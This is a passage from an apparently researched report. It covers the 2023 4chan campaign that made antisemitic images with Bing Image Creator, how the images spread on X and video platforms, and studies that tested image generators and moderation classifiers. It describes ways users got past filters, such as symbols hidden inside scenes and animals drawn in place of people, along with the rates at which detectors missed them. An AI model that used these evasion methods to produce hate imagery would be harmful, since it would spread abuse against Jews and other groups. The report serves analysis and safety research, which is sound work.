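The safeguards that users can see have changed less. According to a June 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions*, the system blocks a prompt and notifies the user if it detects that the result could be harmful. Repeated violations can lead to an automatic temporary suspension, and several suspensions can lead to a permanent one, which the user can appeal. Anyone can report a harmful image through a form. Living artists, celebrities and organisations can also use the form to request limits on images associated with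 their names and brands. Such limits would help a company in Disney's position, but they would do little for an ethnic or religious group, because propagandists can caricature the group without naming it.

Microsoft also labels the images. The June version of its help page describes a watermark in the bottom left corner and content credentials, a record of the image's origin that is stored in the file under the C2PA industry standard. By August, the page described the visible watermark as something users could choose to add. Neither label would have hindered people on /pol/ much, because they were already editing their pictures before posting them. Cropping removes the watermark, and a screenshot doesn't copy the credentials.

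## Where the images went, and what later studies found

### The turn after 7 October

The press had been covering the 4chan campaign for two days when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The threads had been antisemitic from the start, but after the attack Jews seem to have become their main target. A Washington Post story reprinted by the Sun Journal reported that users opened numerous threads for AI memes about Jews, some of them Holocaust-themed. Cauberghs found that most users sided with Hamas in their memes, although 4chan is not known for supporting Islamic causes. Others boasted of making pro-Israel propaganda, which Kaplan took as an attempt to inflame tensions over the war. Nobody measured the share of antisemitic images before and after the attack, so the evidence for this shift in targets is what observers noticed in the threads.

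In his article for Media Matters, published on 10 November, Kaplan counted more than 300 cases of /pol/ users posting the link to Bing's image generator since late September. The threads with the link had drawn at least 100,000 replies, or roughly 330 per link, close to the 300 at which a /pol/ thread stops returning to the top of the board. His cases were therefore probably separate threads that filled up, about seven a day for six weeks. Bellingcat had already found 254 posts by 6 October, but it counted any post that mentioned the address.

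The number of replies is not the number of images made, because people in these threads also talk, argue, ask for advice and repost pictures that others have made. Some of the AI images in the replies may also have been harmless or come from other programs. But the figure leaves out every picture that a user saved or posted elsewhere and never posted in the thread.

### Two million views on X

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found 43 different images from the 4chan campaign on X, with a combined 2.2 million views between 5 October and 16 November 2023. The Washington Post verified the research. Verified accounts made more than half of the posts. Their owners pay X a monthly fee, and X's algorithms favour their posts.

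That is an average of about 51,000 views per image, but a few images drew many more. The most widely shared post, a montage of scenes from an imaginary Pixar film about Nazi Germany, had more than half a million views by mid-December. A fake film poster that blamed Jews for the 9/11 attacks drew about 384,000 across two posts by the same user. If all those views fell within the study period and the montage counted as one image, these two images accounted for about 40% of the total, and the other 41 averaged about 32,000 views each.

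Some public figures also posted the images. A former Republican candidate for the US Senate in Utah, with 86,000 followers, shared a picture of American soldiers kneeling before a Jewish man on a throne. This was the outcome requested in the guide on /pol/. Sara Aniano, a disinformation analyst at the ADL, told the Post that extremists expect such rhetoric in fringe spaces, "but they love it when it escapes those spaces."

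On 7 December, CCDH reported 66 of the posts to X as hate speech. By the following Monday, X had removed one and limited the visibility of two. The Post confirmed two days later that the other 63 were still up, and judged that most appeared to break X's rules on hateful conduct.

Difficulty spotting AI images cannot explain this, because the researchers had pointed X to each post. X seems to have treated the AI images much like other hateful material. Researchers for CCDH's *Israel-Gaza crisis* had reported 200 hateful posts on 31 October and found 98% of them still up a week later. CCDH's *Understanding Antisemitism on Social Media* describes a further test that month, in which X left up 85% of 140 antisemitic posts. CCDH cautions that it chose the 200 posts to test moderation, so they were not a representative sample of posts about the war.

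X did not answer when the Post asked whether the memes violated its policies. A month earlier, X (2023) had said in an update on the war that it had activated a crisis protocol and could enforce its rules by restricting a post's reach or removing it. X said it had acted on more than 325,000 pieces of content that broke its rules, and on more than 25,000 under its policy on synthetic and manipulated media, according to The Morung Express' *X takes action over 325K posts, 375K accounts for Israel-Hamas war violations*. Without an estimate of how many posts broke the rules, these numbers do not show what share X caught. Elon Musk, X's owner, has said he is personally against antisemitism but has also defended the presence of some antisemitic content on the site as a consequence of free speech.

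CCDH traced the images to 4chan but not to a particular tool. Some of the 43 may have been made with Stable Diffusion, so it is impossible to say how many of the 2.2 million views were of images made with Microsoft's tool. The study also does not show how many of the campaign's images never left 4chan. It covered only X, which CCDH chose because it thought cuts to moderation had made the site especially hospitable to hate, but the researchers saw several of the same images on TikTok, Instagram, Reddit, YouTube and Facebook. The total is therefore a minimum for the images' reach, and it does not show that X was worse than its competitors.

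In *Big Government And Big Corporations Wage World War On Free Speech*, Gutentag and Shellenberger (2023) objected that CCDH had assumed its conclusion by picking X for this reason, and that neither CCDH nor the Post had released the data, so readers could not confirm that the posts were hateful. The complaint about the data is fair, since outsiders can't check how CCDH selected the images. But the Post's own journalists had looked at the posts, and the ones they describe, such as cartoon Nazis leading Jewish children into gas chambers, are clearly hateful.

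X had also sued CCDH over earlier research into hate speech on the site, arguing that the group broke X's terms of service by automatically collecting public posts. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024. The appeal court heard arguments on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled when the Knight Institute last updated *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The institute, which supports CCDH in the case, considers automated collection one of the most important tools for studying social media independently. If X wins, outsiders will find it harder to measure how widely images like these spread.

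### Symbols hidden in ordinary scenes

Cauberghs found that by mid-November 2023, users in the threads were encouraging each other to make a different kind of image, which hid a hateful picture "in plain sight" inside a harmless one. Seen from a distance or at a small size, a village or a crowd would form a Nazi symbol, a slogan or the "Happy Merchant", an old antisemitic caricature. According to the Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Generative Hate*, these "magic eye" pictures developed from images with hidden words, which became common in late 2023.

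For this technique, the user supplies a written description and a plain picture of the symbol or word. The software then arranges the light, shadows and objects of the scene to follow the shape in the picture. Bing Image Creator accepted only written requests, so people used other tools for this, such as Stable Diffusion with an add-on called ControlNet, and no change to Bing's filters could have stopped them.

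The images spread beyond 4chan, and the ADL found examples on Telegram, TikTok, X and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Two showed crowds, one on a highway and one crossing water, arranged to form the Happy Merchant. Both came with text about an "invasion", and the ADL read them as versions of the "Great Replacement" theory. On 20 April 2024, Hitler's birthday, the Michigan chapter of the white supremacist group White Lives Matter displayed propaganda on three rented billboards near Detroit. One showed what appears to be an AI-generated mountain range with Hitler's image in it. The rental company apologised and said the messages had been discreet enough to get past its filters. The ADL wrote that such offline use was not yet widespread.

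Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested whether moderation software can detect the messages hidden in these pictures. They combined 62 hateful words and symbols with 30 harmless scenes, such as forests and deserts, to make 1,860 images. Three team members looked for the hidden messages and found them in 1,571 images. They could see the message immediately in 1,031 of these, and in the other 540 only after blurring, shrinking or otherwise altering the picture.

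The software did far worse. The best of six moderation classifiers, a free research tool called Q16, flagged 85% of the hate symbols shown openly but only 24.5% of those concealed in a scene. Microsoft's two commercial moderation services each flagged fewer than 1% of the concealed messages. Qu and colleagues also tested nine vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture. GPT-4o recognised every message shown openly but only about 3% of the concealed ones, and none of the nine models recognised much more than 10% of the concealed messages.

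The software failed even on images whose message the annotators saw immediately, and Q16 caught about a quarter of those. A symbol that software misses is therefore not necessarily too faint to do much harm. Still, Cauberghs compares the images to an inside joke, and an ordinary viewer would probably miss more than the annotators, who knew which symbols to look for.

Qu and colleagues trace the failure to the part of the software that turns a picture into numbers. In the openly available models they examined, this was usually CLIP, which OpenAI also used in DALL-E 3's classifier for racy images. CLIP learned from captions, which mostly describe a picture's most obvious content, so its numbers capture the forest but hardly any of the symbol. Blurring the image and then raising its contrast removed the distracting detail and raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to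 82%. These figures cover only hateful images, so they don't show how many harmless pictures a filter would refuse after the same treatment.

### Counts from 2024 to 2026

Gaba and De Cristofaro studied what /mwg/ users were making in 2024. From 900 images dated April to July, they identified 66 distinct AI-generated ones. They classed 19 of these (28.8%) as racist and 19 as antisemitic, though an image could be in both groups. Another 9.1% contained Nazi imagery, and about 70% showed recognisable figures.

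The percentages do not reliably show what was in the threads. Even with a random sample of 66, a result of 28.8% would be consistent with a true share of about 18% to 40%. This sample was not random, because only about 100 of the 900 images came from /mwg/ itself. The rest, more than 800, came from an X account that reposts 4chan material, and whoever ran it had already chosen which images to show.

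The software that sorted AI images from the rest was also weak. According to its documentation, *AI image detector* (2022), it was meant for artistic images, its training data included no DALL-E 3 images, and it might misclassify screenshots. It probably missed many AI images, because the researchers found few considering that one of their sources was a thread series they describe as dedicated to them.

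Gaba and De Cristofaro used a program that finds near-identical pictures and found matches between the threads and the X account. They did not say how many, but the matches are direct evidence that AI images were still appearing in both places months after the first reports.

By 2025 the largest audiences were on video platforms. In *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), CyberWell, an Israeli non-profit that monitors online antisemitism, examined 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026. It counted 30.3 million views, an average of nearly 99,000 per post. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube carried 79.2% of the posts. Instagram had about a quarter of the posts but almost two thirds of the engagement. The material now included songs and videos as well as pictures, and a third of the posts called for or justified violence against Jews.

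These numbers can't be compared directly with CCDH's. CyberWell counted posts, while CCDH counted images, each of which several people might have posted. CyberWell also covered more platforms and a longer period, and did not limit itself to material from 4chan. Its analysts searched for antisemitic keywords and identified AI-generated posts from clues such as labels, watermarks and captions, so they could easily have missed an unlabelled picture with an innocent caption. The report shows that individual posts can reach very large audiences, but not how common such posts are.

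TikTok had removed 88.2% of the posts and Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had removed 67%, compared with 28.1% for YouTube and 20% for X. CyberWell links the higher rates to TikTok's and Meta's more explicit rules on AI-generated content. CyberWell's own reports of violations may also have contributed, because it is a "trusted flagger" for both companies, although it has the same status at YouTube. Even on the stricter platforms, violent posts often got hundreds of thousands of views before the companies removed them. The posts that stayed up mostly relied on coded language, stereotypes or humour, or carried a label such as "#satire".

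### Cartoon animals in place of people

*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test of image generators on this kind of material, used scenes from /pol/ to study what happens when a hateful picture shows animals instead of people. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as rats, and a recent AI-generated image that mocked Black women as a gorilla in a pink wig reached 3.9 million views on TikTok before the platform removed it.

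The researchers began with 792 images posted on /pol/ between 1 and 15 March 2026. Two reviewers kept an image only if both considered it a hateful depiction of a group and the hatred lay in a scene that words could describe, not in a caption. This left 35 images. The researchers described each scene in five versions, replacing the people with a cat, a rabbit, a fox, a pig or Labubu, a popular toy with a toothy grin. Writing each version in English and Chinese produced 350 prompts.

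For two further tasks, the researchers selected 30 hateful images of people from Wikimedia Commons, a free media library. In one task, the model had to replace the people in the picture with animals. In the other, it did this in a conversation and then changed the animals' poses in a second step. They ran each item three times on every suitable model with its default settings, which made 14,250 queries in total.

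| Task | Source of the scenes | Queries | Produced an image | Share of those images that were hateful | GPT Image 2: queries that led to a hateful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 35 images from /pol/ | 8,400 | 94.7% | 99.1% | 66.6% |
| Editing | 30 images from Wikimedia Commons | 3,150 | 92.2% | 89.1% | 68.0% |
| Two-step conversation | The same 30 images | 2,700 | 83.9% | 93.3% | 75.3% |

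Overall, the models produced an image for 92.1% of the queries, and 95.9% of those images were hateful. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was the most restrictive model on every task. It still produced an image for two thirds of the text prompts (77.3% of those in Chinese and 55.8% of those in English), and all of those images were hateful. The other seven models that took text prompts produced hateful images for 94.0% to 99.3% of them.

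Casual viewers would probably have judged a smaller share of the images hateful, because the people who labelled them had first seen the versions with human figures and knew which stereotype to look for. The 14,250 queries also came from only 65 scenes, and repeating a scene with a different animal does not make it a new case. Of the 35 scenes from /pol/, four targeted Jews. More importantly, Chu and colleagues did not run the same prompts with people in them. The models might have drawn those just as readily, so the results don't show that using animals got the prompts past the safeguards.

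There is better evidence that animals confuse detectors. Chu and colleagues tested five detectors on 4,370 of the hateful images. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, detected 73.9%, and three of the others each detected fewer than 58%. GPT-5.5 had detected all 30 of the Wikimedia originals with human figures, but it detected 76.6% of the versions edited to contain animals. OpenAI's dedicated moderation service flagged none of the 30 originals, so Chu and colleagues left it out of the main test.

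They also found an effective remedy. One model describes the picture, a second rewrites the description with people in place of the animals, and a third judges the result. This caught 92.7% of the hateful images in a test set and wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless ones. But it requires three model calls per picture, and the harmless pictures showed everyday or positive scenes, which are an easier test than satirical cartoons about racism would be.

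Like the 4chan users' prompts, those in AnimalFarm describe scenes whose hateful meaning depends on the clothes, the props and who is doing what to whom. But AnimalFarm uses animals to stand for people, which most of the 2023 images did not. Someone looking at the picture of an Orthodox Jewish man in the cockpit could see which group it attacked. If a cat takes his place, a filter must first work out that the cat represents a Jew.

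Chu and colleagues found that in 2026 image generators from at least six companies, including OpenAI, still produced most of the hateful /pol/ scenes requested in this form. They did not test Bing Image Creator, DALL-E 3 or the MAI models that Microsoft now uses. They also reached the OpenAI and Google models through APIs, and a consumer product built on the same model may add filters. Their results therefore can't show whether Microsoft's tool has improved since October 2023.
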